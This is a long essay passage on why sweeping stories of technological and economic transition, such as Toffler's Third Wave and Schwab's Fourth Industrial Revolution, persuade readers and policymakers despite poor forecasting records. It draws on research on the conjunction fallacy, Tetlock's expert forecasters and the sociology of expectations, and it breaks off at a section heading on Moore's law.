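# Why sweeping stories of technological and economic transition persuade despite poor predictive records

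## What a transition narrative claims and how it is built

A transition narrative is a story in which a technology moves a whole economy and society from one era to the next. Steam ends the age of the farm, or the computer ends the age of the factory, and families, governments and habits of mind change along with the work. Writers have told such stories since the nineteenth century, when Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels expected the industry that had ended feudalism to end capitalism too. By 1980, versions included Zbigniew Brzezinski's "technetronic age", the sociologist Daniel Bell's "post-industrial society" and the "scientific-technological revolution" of Soviet futurists. Today's version concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such stories have always had believers, although many of the older ones were wrong about dates,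 social effects or both.

### Narrow forecasts and large stories

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, for example that the number of transistors on a chip will double by the end of 2028. Anyone can check it by counting the transistors. A projection is a claim about what will happen if a trend continues. For example, if the number of transistors doubles every two years, a chip will carry thirty-two times as many in ten years. A scenario describes one possible future in detail, such as a working day in 2040 in an office without clerks, and its writer need not think it likely.

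Transition narratives usually contain some of each, but they are broader than any of them and much harder to prove wrong. A forecast about chip density has failed if density stalls, but if working from home spreads more slowly than a proponent of the information age expected, a supporter can always reply that the age is still arriving.

A narrow forecast also lets a reader inspect the reasons for it. In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans compares two machines that looked like expensive toys. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly only 200 metres, but nothing in principle stopped it from getting better, and Louis Blériot crossed the Channel six years later. The Bell Rocket Belt flew for only 21 seconds because it burned almost a litre of fuel every second. People could work out in 1962 that half an hour in the air would take nearly two tonnes of fuel, far more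 than anyone could carry. Evans asks anyone who makes a claim of this kind for a theory of why the technology will improve and a theory of why people will change what they do. A transition narrative needs many theories of the second kind, because it makes claims about families, firms and parliaments.

A forecaster's hit rate is the share of their checkable predictions judged correct, so twenty correct out of fifty is a hit rate of 40 per cent. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 per cent chance, about seventy should happen. A reference class is the set of past cases used for comparison with a new case, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Suppose an inventor announces that a new gadget will be in most homes within twenty years. Household gadgets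 launched with similar promises would be a natural reference class, and if five in a hundred of them reached most homes in that time, the base rate is 5 per cent.

A transition narrative depends heavily on which class of technologies it compares its own with, and much of the disagreement over such narratives is about that choice. Believers compare their technology with the few general-purpose technologies, which spread to most sectors and prompt further inventions. Electricity, for example, went from lighting streets to driving factory machines, and it made the radio possible. Doubters compare the new technology with everything that somebody once called revolutionary.

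### Toffler's three waves

*The Third Wave* (1980), by the American futurist Alvin Toffler, is the genre's model case. It divides history since the invention of farming into three waves. The First Wave, agricultural civilisation, began around 8000 BC and had no rival until some time between 1650 and 1750. The Second Wave, industrial civilisation, then dominated until it peaked in the United States in the decade beginning about 1955, when white-collar and service workers first outnumbered blue-collar ones and the computer, commercial jet travel and the contraceptive pill came into wide use. The Third Wave covers everything since. Toffler acknowledged that this scheme was rough, but wrote that chopping the past into "12 or 38 or 157 pieces" would mean losing sight of the major divisions.

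Three eras are just enough to suggest a trend. The First Wave took thousands of years and the Second took three hundred, and from those two cases Toffler extrapolated that the Third would likely take a few decades.

Toffler insisted that the industrial revolution had no single cause and that technology by itself does not drive history, and he complained that rival labels for the new age fixed on one factor. But he also treated the breakup of the nuclear family, the energy crisis, the spread of cults and cable television, and separatist movements from Quebec to Corsica as parts of one phenomenon, "the death of industrialism and the rise of a new civilization". In practice he uses the Third Wave as a cause, and the explanation is partly circular. The wave is supposed to explain why families are breaking up, but their breakup is also part of what he means by the wave. He did argue for some of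 the links at length. On energy, he argued that deposits were finite, the costs of extraction and new plant were rising, pollution was getting worse, and many people would fight the police to stop a nuclear reactor.

Toffler concluded from those reasons that the question was not whether a new energy base would replace the old one "but how soon". He also called the transfer of decisions away from central government "absolutely unavoidable". Yet in the introduction to the same book, he wrote that nobody can know the future, that readers should treat every "will" as uncertain, and that the book was "not an objective forecast". His defenders can cite these caveats to deny that he made a prophecy, even though readers who remember the chapters remember one.

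Toffler also gave readers a role in the transition. "We are the final generation of an old civilization", he wrote, and the first of a new one, and he attributed much personal confusion to standing between them. He saw most people in rich countries as Second Wave people defending a dying order, Third Wave people building the next one, or a mix of both, "whether we know it or not". He called people who resisted "blind men". This treats disagreement as a symptom of the transition, which makes critics easier to dismiss. The new civilization was already on its way, but the transition could be peaceful if elites were flexible or bloody if they were rigid, so readers still had something urgent to do.

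Toffler supported his forecast of a Third Wave largely by historical analogy, inferring that the new change would unfold as industrialisation had. He pointed to nineteenth-century Europeans who sensed that industry would triumph over unmechanised farming, and who foresaw bigger cities, faster transport and mass education. They were right, and he argued that people who could see the Third Wave were now in the same position. The comparison leaves out the nineteenth-century visionaries who were just as confident but wrong, and a reader in 1980 had no obvious way to tell which group Toffler belonged to.

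The wave gathered force from "about 1955", reached other industrial countries at slightly different times, and would finish in a few decades. Counting from 1980, that could mean 2000 or 2030.

### Schwab's fourth revolution

The same parts appear thirty-six years later in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016) by Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum. Schwab began with the move from foraging to farming and then counted four industrial revolutions: steam and railways from about 1760 to 1840, electricity and the assembly line around 1900, computers from the 1960s, and a fourth from the turn of this century, for which he gave no end date.

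Toffler's Third Wave and Schwab's third revolution both rest largely on the arrival of the computer. Toffler told his readers in 1980 that a new era was beginning, and Schwab told his the same in 2016, a generation further into what Toffler would have called the same transition. Schwab admitted that some academics saw only the third revolution continuing. He counted a new one because the pace of change was exponential, the change was broader and deeper, and it transformed entire systems. These are all differences of degree, and he set no threshold for telling a fourth revolution from a late stage of the third.

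As evidence of speed, he wrote that the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, while the internet "permeated across the globe in less than a decade". Just before that, he noted that four billion people, more than half the world's population, had no internet access. Both statements can be true only if "permeated" means that the internet had reached most countries. But an economic transition depends on how many people use a technology, and by that measure the internet's spread was less than half complete.

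In Schwab's account, the driving force is a fusion of technologies across the physical, digital and biological worlds, all of them dependent on computing. He argued that momentous change was coming, "inevitably so", and that a company should ask only when disruption would arrive and in what form. Yet he also denied that technology is an outside force beyond human control. *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016), the World Economic Forum's announcement of his book, describes the revolution as "within the control of all of us", provided that people collaborate. His account also includes doubters, described more mildly as decision-makers stuck in "traditional, linear" thinking.

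Schwab was easier to prove wrong than Toffler in one respect, because he reproduced a survey of dated forecasts. More than 800 executives and experts from the information and communications industry had judged whether each of 21 "tipping points" would occur by 2025. That date has passed, so anyone can now check the forecasts. But Schwab's main claim doesn't depend on any one of them, so several could be wrong and he could still say that the revolution was under way.

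People objected to the language of inevitability long before Schwab used it. *Prophets of Inevitability*, a 1998 column in MIT Technology Review, criticizes the economist Lester Thurow for describing technological change as a "tectonic force" that people must obey and can never master. The columnist replied that historians and sociologists of technology find choices and conflicts where the prophets see laws. Household refrigerators, for instance, run on electric motors instead of gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers' choices decades ago. The example shows that the form of a technology can be open, but a careful believer in inevitability might claim only that people could not have done without refrigerators, which the example does not disprove.

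### Who believed them

*The Third Wave* appeared in at least sixteen languages. In October 1983 the Chinese premier, Zhao Ziyang, cited it in a speech to economic and technology officials, and Chinese presses later printed as many as a million copies. In the United States, according to The New Republic, liberals used Newt Gingrich's admiration for Toffler and his wife and collaborator, Heidi, as proof that Gingrich was wacky.

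Stage theory, the claim that societies pass through a fixed sequence of economic eras, is a close relative of the transition narrative and provides the fullest case of influence on policy. Walt Rostow, an economic historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out his version in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), subtitled *A Non-Communist Manifesto*. His sequence included a "takeoff" into self-sustaining growth. By then he was advising John F. Kennedy, and in 1961 he entered the White House as a deputy on national security. By early 1966, according to the Wilson Center, he was Lyndon Johnson's special assistant for national security affairs.

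Rostow took his theory with him into policymaking. In August 1961 the United States and the Latin American republics set up the Alliance for Progress, an aid programme that Kennedy's officials planned along rigidly Rostovian lines, according to American Foreign Relations' *Development Doctrine and Modernization Theory*. A big push of investment and reform was supposed to bring on the takeoff, and Rostow predicted self-sustaining growth within the decade. After a year, growth was far below target. Some $20 billion in aid achieved little, and the theorists blamed inept bureaucrats, personnel problems and stubborn Latin American leaders. The historian Michael Latham concludes that nobody ever held the theory itself to account.

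Persuasion seems to explain only part of this. Soviet aid to poor countries had alarmed Washington, which wanted an answer to it. Ish-Shalom (2006) points out in *Theory Gets Real, and the Case for a Normative Ethic* that the government was paying for research on development before it took up the results. He calls Rostow a key figure but "by no means singular". The theory seems to have shaped a policy that the Cold War would have produced in some form anyway.

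South Africa took up Schwab's phrase within three years of his book. President Cyril Ramaphosa set up a commission on the fourth industrial revolution and chaired it himself. Its task included proposing the country's overarching strategy, according to the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (2020). He then wrote an essay for Brookings, an American think tank, titled *A national strategy for harnessing the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020), in which he called the revolution "the great tectonic shift of our time", very nearly Thurow's metaphor. When he received the commission's report in August 2020, during the pandemic, he asked for the revolution to be a "pivot for economic recovery" (SAnews, *President Ramaphosa receives report on 4IR*, 2020). These statements show that a president adopted the vocabulary. They are weaker evidence that the story changed what his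 government did, since the measures he listed included fibre-optic cable and more broadband spectrum, which a president with no theory of industrial revolutions might also have wanted.

### The puzzle

Governments and readers can drop an adviser who keeps being wrong, but when a transition narrative proves wrong, they tend to replace it with another built from the same parts. One explanation is that the story's form makes it feel more probable than the evidence warrants. Another is that people can raise money and coordinate work around a shared future whether or not it arrives. The stories may also keep their audience because they are partly right, or because they are useful without being right.

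All of this assumes that the predictive record is poor, which people dispute. William Bennett, a former US education secretary, asked why futurists write books when they could play the stock market. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1980) thought that Toffler's talent was for turning current ideas into slogans. Toffler lends this some support in his own notes, where he reports that Bell had traced the term "post-industrial" to an English writer of 1917. But Parag Khanna, in *The Annotated Toffler*, credits the Tofflers with anticipating the Information Age before it had a name, and with telling the telephone company AT&T that it would have to break up a decade before the government forced it to. The credit for the Information Age can only belong to Toffler's earlier work, such as *Future Shock* (1970), because by 1980 he was listing "Information Age" among the phrases already in use.

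Anecdotes like these will not settle whether transition narratives predict poorly, since admirers and critics can each pick the predictions that suit them. Testing that claim as strictly as the narratives themselves requires a list of predictions chosen without regard to how they turned out, the share that came true, and the same scoring for sceptics who said that little would change.

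## First explanation: the form of the story makes it feel probable

Toffler asked readers to accept a chain of events in which a new energy base replaces the old one, the nuclear family breaks up, central governments lose power, and a new civilization takes over. Each event seems to lead to the next, so the whole chain can feel more convincing than any single event in it. Yet adding an event can never make the chain more probable, because that event might not happen. Since the 1970s psychologists have run many experiments on judgments of this kind, mostly with students and small invented problems. If their results carry over to books about the future, a transition narrative feels probable partly because of how its author structured it.

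### An invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would completely suspend relations that year. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent, and the second group's was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high.

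The two averages cannot both be right. At a probability of 0.47 per cent, 47 out of 10,000 possible versions of 1983 would contain an invasion followed by a break. At least 47 would then contain a break, and the number should be higher, because the superpowers could also have fallen out over Berlin or a shot-down airliner. Yet the average estimate from forecasters who considered the break alone implies only 14. Together, the estimates violate the rule that the probability of A and B cannot exceed the probability of B. Judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts is the conjunction fallacy.

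No forecaster contradicted himself, since each answered only one of the questions. A defender could add that the mention of Poland was useful information. Perhaps the analysts who considered only the break had not thought of how it could happen, and the others were right to give higher estimates because they had been shown a way. This defence makes the forecasters look more reasonable, but it concedes that their estimates depended on whether somebody had supplied a plausible route to the outcome, and supplying such routes is most of what a writer of transition narratives does.

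The defence also fails for experiments in which the same person compared both statements. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey, and asked which was more probable: that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight per cent wrongly chose the second. The psychologists then changed the second statement to say that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated man, Mr. G., was over 55. The share of errors fell to 29 per cent. Age helps to explain a heart attack only when both belong to the same man, so the causal link seems to account for about half of the errors.

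In their best-known problem, Linda is 31, outspoken and a former philosophy student who cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of 142 undergraduates, 85 per cent thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. Training in statistics reduced the error but did not eliminate it. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent still rated the combined description as more probable.

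Tversky and Kahneman thought this was why scenarios appeal to people. An analyst can make a scenario more convincing by adding plausible causes and typical consequences, just as a lawyer can strengthen a case by guessing at a motive, but these additions cannot raise the probability that the whole account is true. Suppose that Toffler's new energy base, new family and decentralised state each had a 70 per cent chance of arriving. If the three were independent, the chance of getting all of them would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Toffler would have said that one wave was carrying all three, and if so the figure should be higher, but it could not exceed 70 per cent. A reader who finds the three together more believable than the new energy base alone has made the forecasters' mistake.

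The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such errors mostly come from how the experimenters put the question. He thought people judge the probability of a single event badly, but do much better when asked how many cases out of a hundred. Tversky and Kahneman's own data support him to a large extent. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. Their estimates broke the rule 65 per cent of the time. The error rate fell to 25 per cent when other students were asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and to 11 per cent when the question also asked for the number of men over 55. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, an account of the dispute, sympathises with Gigerenzer's programme but much less with his wish to overturn the original findings.

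Gigerenzer's point limits what we can conclude from the fallacy about the human mind, but it gives readers of transition narratives much less protection. Toffler and Schwab each described one future in continuous prose, and neither asked how many of a hundred industrial societies would follow that path. Readers can ask this themselves, and the heart-attack results suggest that it would help, but few are likely to do so without a prompt.

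### Imagining an outcome, and explaining it

A story may make its ending seem more probable just by getting people to picture it, even without extra detail. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. He repeated the exercise with 93 students, who imagined the coming season of a champion college football team. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, the reward for a successful year, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

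The football result is a reason for caution because picturing success changed expectations of a vivid event at the end of the season but not of a duller number, although both depended on the same games. Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, but this had no additional effect. He concluded that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily.

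The psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a different mechanism in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of such experiments. To explain how something might come about, people have to assume for a while that it is true and see how well the evidence fits. Meanwhile, they read ambiguous evidence in its favour and stop looking for alternatives, and some of the resulting confidence remains afterwards. If Koehler is right, anything that leads people to treat a claim as true for a while should make them more confident in it. Toffler asks readers to do this for hundreds of pages when he invites them to see the news of 1980 as a collision of waves.

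The effect occurs even when people know the story is fiction. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which participants read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later commit suicide or give money to the Peace Corps. Everyone knew the event was hypothetical, but those who had explained it thought it more likely. In another experiment the paper cites, people who had invented explanations for a social theory remained more confident in it a week later. That is the longest period the paper mentions, and transition narratives last for decades, so something else must also sustain them.

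Hirt and Markman ran three experiments of their own on how to weaken the effect, asking some participants to explain one outcome and others to explain two. Explaining a second outcome made judgments less lopsided, but only if that outcome was plausible. It did not have to be the opposite of the first, because explaining it led people to think of further possibilities unprompted. A sceptical review may therefore do less to correct the impression left by *The Third Wave* than an account of another plausible future, such as one in which computers spread everywhere but families and governments stay much as they are, though publishers sell few books of that kind.

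### One cause for many effects

Toffler attributed cults, cable television, Quebec separatism and the price of oil to a single wave of change. An explanation that traces many effects to one cause is attractive in itself. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo told students about an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. The alien could have one disease that caused both symptoms, or two diseases that each caused one. Among students who weren't told how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose the single disease.

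That choice is sensible if all three diseases are equally common, since catching one illness is usually likelier than catching two. So Lombrozo told 144 other students how many aliens, out of 750, had each disease. For some students, 50 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. Having both common diseases was then ten times as likely as having the rare one, yet more than a third of those students still chose the rare one as the more satisfying explanation. Across all the combinations of numbers she tried, 71 per cent chose the single disease. Fewer students chose it as it became less probable, but they behaved as though an explanation with one cause had started out about four times as likely as one with two.

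Lombrozo also found that students who committed themselves to a simple but unlikely explanation could go on to overestimate how common its cause was. Roughly the same thing happens when somebody who believes in a wave of change begins to see it everywhere. The preference for simple explanations gave way when the evidence left no doubt that the complicated explanation was more probable.

In a later review, *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016), she reported that both children and adults favour explanations that are broad as well as simple. The preference for simplicity depends, however, on how causes and effects are arranged. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, it was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects. It was modest when the causes had to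 explain a single effect that either account could produce, and it reversed under a third arrangement. Transition narratives use the arrangement that favoured simplicity most, because they explain otherwise unrelated changes by a single technology.

The preference for simple explanations can still be rational. Newton advised against assuming more causes than are needed, and scientists have good statistical reasons to distrust a theory that has a separate cause for every observation. Sometimes one technology does cause many changes, as electricity did. But Lombrozo's students could look up how common each alien disease was, and nobody has a comparable table for civilizations. Toffler had only two earlier waves to go on. Lombrozo's evidence suggests that when people lack such information, they judge an explanation by its simplicity and believe they are judging its probability.

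### Confident advisers

People also judge a forecast by the forecaster's manner. Paul Price and Eric Stone showed college students two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated the chances that 24 fictional stocks would rise. Both were right about the same number of stocks, but one gave more extreme probabilities. Two thirds of the students would have hired that adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). The published paper, *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), reports the same tendency in three experiments, even though the cautious adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the extreme one was not. The students believed that the overconfident adviser knew more, and in one experiment they also believed that he had been right more often.

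*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, by Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore, describes a study in which participants sold advice to others. The sellers were overconfident, which helped them sell, and they became more overconfident when they had to compete with each other. In *Leadership & overconfidence*, Moore and Bazerman (2023) see a similar "arms race" among politicians, each of whom has a reason to sound surer than the last. Authors with theories of the coming age also have many competitors. A book arguing that a transition may or may not be under way, at an unknown speed, would have trouble competing with Toffler's "absolutely unavoidable".

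But confident advisers can lose credibility when people see that they were wrong. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, had 184 people guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, with help from an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Advisers claimed either about 95 per cent or about 30 per cent confidence, and were either right or wrong five times in a row. Participants learned the true weight after each guess, and they rated the confident but wrong advisers low on credibility. In a second experiment, Sah and her colleagues withheld the true answers or charged for them, and the confident advisers kept their influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less willing to pay for an adviser's record when the adviser sounded sure.

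The position of a transition narrative's readers is much closer to that of participants in the second experiment. In 1980 nobody could look up how the Third Wave had turned out, and by the time anyone could, checking meant finding an old book and deciding what would count as a correct prediction. Even an easy check may not always be enough. According to a press report on another of Moore's weight-guessing experiments, Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, buyers of advice preferred confident sources enough to forgive a poor record.

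Some people distrust highly confident forecasts. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people a short test of whether they question the first answer that comes to mind. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and rated a moderately confident forecaster above a highly confident one. High scorers made an exception when the situation itself seemed highly certain. Writers who claim that history leaves no alternative may benefit from that exception, because they present the situation as certain, which makes their confidence seem justified. Nobody seems to have tested this on books about the future.

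### How far a story moves its readers

Each of these experiments isolates one ingredient of a story. Communication researchers have also tested whole stories, and the effects are smaller than admirers of storytelling suggest. For *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave students a story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The students who reported being most absorbed ended up with beliefs closest to those the story implied, for instance about how dangerous malls are. Telling them that the story was fiction made little difference. Since Green and Brock mostly measured absorption and could not reliably produce it, some of the students may have been absorbed because they already agreed.

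Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard (2016) pooled experiments that compared people who received a story with people who received no message. Their *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives on Beliefs, Attitudes, Intentions, and Behaviors* reports a correlation of 0.17 between receiving a story and holding the belief it favours, based on 37 tests with 7,376 people. For attitudes, the correlation was 0.19. A correlation of 0.17 means that if you picked one person from each group at random, the one who received the story would hold the belief more strongly about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 if stories had no effect.

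Two meta-analyses of health messages offer even less support for the persuasive power of stories. *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (Lijiang Shen, Vivian Sheer and Ruobing Li, 2015) found an average correlation of only about 0.06 between the use of stories and persuasion, with a reliable effect for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* (Simon Zebregs and colleagues, 2015) compared stories directly with statistics and found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions.

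The experiments may understate how much narrative form influenced Toffler's readers. Participants read a few pages about sunscreen or smoking, once, on a subject they did not choose, whereas Toffler's readers chose his book, spent days on it and then heard politicians repeat its vocabulary. Many small effects could add up to a large one, but the experiments do not measure this, and opponents of a transition narrative can tell stories too. Toffler and Schwab also supplied plenty of figures, so we cannot credit their success to the story alone. The experimental results suggest that narrative form has a real but modest effect on belief. That would help explain why many readers found the Third Wave plausible, but it does not fully explain the million Chinese copies.

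The result on intentions may matter more for transition narratives than the result on beliefs. Most officials who adopted the idea of a fourth industrial revolution had to decide what to do next, and may never have had to judge how probable it was.

### Tetlock's experts

Students guessing about aliens and stocks differ greatly from the people who write and endorse theories of history. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied a group much more like those people. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Nearly all had postgraduate training, about half had doctorates, and they averaged about twelve years of relevant experience. He promised them anonymity and collected more than 82,000 probability estimates over almost two decades.

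Tetlock's main type of question had three possible answers that covered every outcome. He might ask whether a country's economic growth over the next few years would stay within its recent range, rise above it or fall below it. The expert gave each answer a probability, such as 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the three had to total 100. Tetlock asked about both the experts' own specialities and regions they did not study, over short and longer periods.

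Tetlock then scored the answers on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is not enough by itself, because someone who knows that growth stays in its usual range half the time can always answer "50 per cent" and be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about a particular country. Discrimination rewards giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

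He compared the experts with a "dart-throwing chimpanzee", which gives each of the three answers a probability of one third, and with some simple statistical rules, such as assuming that the recent trend will continue. The average expert was roughly as accurate as the chimpanzee and clearly less accurate than the better statistical rules. Specialists were hardly more accurate on their own subject than well-read outsiders.

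Tetlock found that experts' politics, their optimism or pessimism, and whether they had a doctorate did little to predict their accuracy, while their style of reasoning predicted it better. He used a questionnaire to place them on a scale borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything, expect it to explain new cases, and are impatient with people who do not see it. Foxes combine many small ideas, change their minds more readily, and doubt that any one scheme will cover politics. Foxes scored better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination. Merely hedging every answer would have improved their calibration but worsened their discrimination. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own field, where their knowledge seems to have given them more material to support the big idea.

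Hedgehogs could complain that Tetlock had given them harder questions, that some mistakes matter less than others, or that they had been nearly right. He rescored the forecasts to allow for each complaint, which narrowed the foxes' lead without reversing it. He also accepted that hedgehogs sometimes foresee a large change that foxes miss, though they raise many false alarms in doing so.

A transition narrative is the kind of book a hedgehog writes. Toffler gathered varied material, as a fox would, from family statistics, energy prices and provincial politics, but he assigned nearly all of it to a single wave. Tetlock's results therefore give some reason to expect such books to predict badly, and he also found a reason for them to sell. The experts whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident and less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock's explanation was that the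 media want a quotable person with a clear story, which hedgehogs supply, while foxes qualify their claims too much for television. Fame may also make predictions worse, since somebody known for one idea has a strong reason to keep predicting it. The link between fame and error was a tendency with many exceptions, but it agrees with Price and Stone's finding that students picked the surer of two advisers.

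Open-minded experts can be more easily swayed by detailed stories than closed-minded ones. In one part of the study, Tetlock had experts consider scenarios for the future of a country, such as Canada at a time when Quebec might have seceded, and "unpack" each possibility into the particular ways it could happen. Suppose an expert starts by giving Canada a 70 per cent chance of staying together and a 30 per cent chance of breaking up. She then imagines a break-up after a referendum, a break-up over debt and a break-up over language rights, and finds each believable enough for 20 per cent. If she still gives 70 per cent to staying together, her probabilities now add up to 130 per cent. Tetlock's experts made a similar mistake, and their totals rose above 100 per cent after unpacking. The foxes overshot by more than the hedgehogs because they were readier to see how each story might come true.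 Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that did not suit them, which in this one exercise kept their totals closer to 100 per cent.

This seems to clash with Hirt and Markman, who found that explaining a second outcome made people's judgments more balanced. The results probably differ because people had to make different kinds of judgments afterwards. Placing a single outcome on one scale makes each new possibility count against the others, but people who judge each possibility separately can raise the probability of every vivid story without lowering the rest. Someone who reads five rival accounts of the next economy is therefore safer than someone who reads one, but only after making the probabilities of the five accounts and "none of these" add up to 100%.

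Tetlock's subjects forecast politics and economics over a few years, and their failures may not carry over to technology. Unlike political forecasters, engineers can often see a trend in cost or chip density continuing for a decade. Evans's contrast between the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the rocket belt depends on this kind of knowledge. The objection is strong for narrow technical forecasts but weaker for transition narratives, because most of their claims are about what families, firms and governments will do once the technology exists, and Tetlock's experts did poorly on such questions. A defender can still say that a story might get the direction of a century right even if its author would fail every question about the next five years, and Tetlock's scores cannot rule that out.

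### Detail and refutation

Detail can also make a forecast more useful. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that a forecast of inflation between 6 and 9 per cent may be more useful than one of between 3 and 12 per cent, although the wider range is more likely to prove correct. A hypothesis has to risk refutation to be useful, and detail adds to that risk. By that standard, authors deserve credit for giving dates, places and mechanisms, as Schwab does for printing his survey of dated forecasts, but not for saying only that great changes are coming.

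A story deserves credit for its details only if its author or readers will count a failed detail against it. When Tetlock asked experts about their failed forecasts, many kept their theory intact by saying that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, that the predicted event had almost happened, or that only their timing was off. Hedgehogs used such defences more than foxes did. So details can help persuade readers when a book comes out, then be treated as inessential when they fail.

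Sometimes a forecast is only "off on the timing". Someone who forecast in 1910 that aeroplanes would carry paying passengers across the Atlantic within ten years would have been right about the aeroplane but nearly twenty years too early. To tell this kind of error from a failed forecast, a reader needs to know in advance how late the event can come before the forecast counts as wrong, and neither Toffler nor Schwab gave a firm date.

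## Second explanation: the story organises money and effort

A minister can doubt that a fourth industrial revolution is under way and still find the phrase useful, because officials, universities and telephone companies can all attach their plans to it and ask for money under the same heading. Such stories can also help investors and engineers, who often have to agree on what to build years before anyone knows whether it will work. If this explanation is right, people repeat transition stories partly because they help with raising money and agreeing on plans, and a story can do that for a long time before anyone finds out it was wrong.

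### How a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists of technology have studied this process since the early 1990s. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that people convert promises about a technology into requirements. Somebody claims that a technology will do something valuable, and the claim attracts allies before anyone can test it. A laboratory wins a grant, a firm assigns staff, and a ministry starts a programme. The allies' plans now depend on the promise, so they press everyone else to deliver their part of it. Engineers who used to ask whether the technology was feasible now have to explain delays. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, describe promise-requirement cycles, since meeting one requirement usually involves making new promises.

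Van Lente's largest example was the worldwide race for high-definition television. In 1986 Japan proposed its system as the world standard. European governments and manufacturers started a rival project so as not to be left behind, without first asking whether viewers wanted sharper pictures. American companies began proposing fully digital systems in 1990, which made both older designs look obsolete, but Europe did not give up its own until 1993. By then the project had budgets, staff and ministers who had defended it, and anyone who stopped it would have had to admit that the money was lost.

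Promises matter most when there is no product to judge. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, point to technologies that need investment before they have proved useful. According to Joly and Le Renard (2021), who study promises about genetics and nuclear energy, a successful promise makes the new technology seem necessary. Van Lente and Arie Rip followed Dutch work on membranes, thin filters that separate substances, and found that people used the label "membrane technology" to argue for funding before it was an established field. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced a whole journal issue on this kind of research in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

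Most of the evidence consists of case studies, and researchers tend to choose cases in which a promise mattered, rarely ones in which it attracted nobody. The studies therefore show clearly how a promise can gather support, but they provide little evidence of how often it does, or how much support a technology would have found without one.

### Investing without probabilities

Investors often cannot resist these stories by calculating, for a reason the economist Frank Knight explained in 1921. He used "risk" for cases where people know the odds, as with a die, and "uncertainty" for cases where they don't, as with an untried technology whose possible outcomes they may not even be able to list. Keynes made the same point about investment in general.

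The sociologist Jens Beckert built on their work in *Imagined Futures* (2016). A company deciding whether to build a factory for a new product cannot look up how often such factories have made money. Its managers instead imagine a future in enough detail to plan around, and act as if it will happen. Beckert calls these images "fictional expectations". They may turn out to be true, but nobody can know that when the decision is made. Since a new industry usually needs many investors at once, anyone who can persuade others to share an imagined future has economic power.

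The economist Robert Shiller argues that economic narratives are contagious, that they mutate and recombine, and that they last until new ones displace them (summarised in Morck, 2025, *Economics*). In the simplest model of an epidemic, the number of carriers grows as long as each one infects more than one other person before recovering. For a story, recovery means losing interest. If each believer convinces two people before losing interest, one believer leads to two more, then four, then eight, until few people are left who haven't heard the story. Truth affects the spread only if it makes people more likely to pass the story on or slower to drop it.

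Booms also produce stories, which is a problem for Shiller's account. People talk more about railways when railway shares are rising, so a rise and fall in the talk does not prove that the talk moved the share prices. An objection to Beckert's account is that investors may lack probabilities only because they have not looked for them. Two cases from the computer industry help with both problems because other people checked the numbers.

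### Moore's law as a schedule

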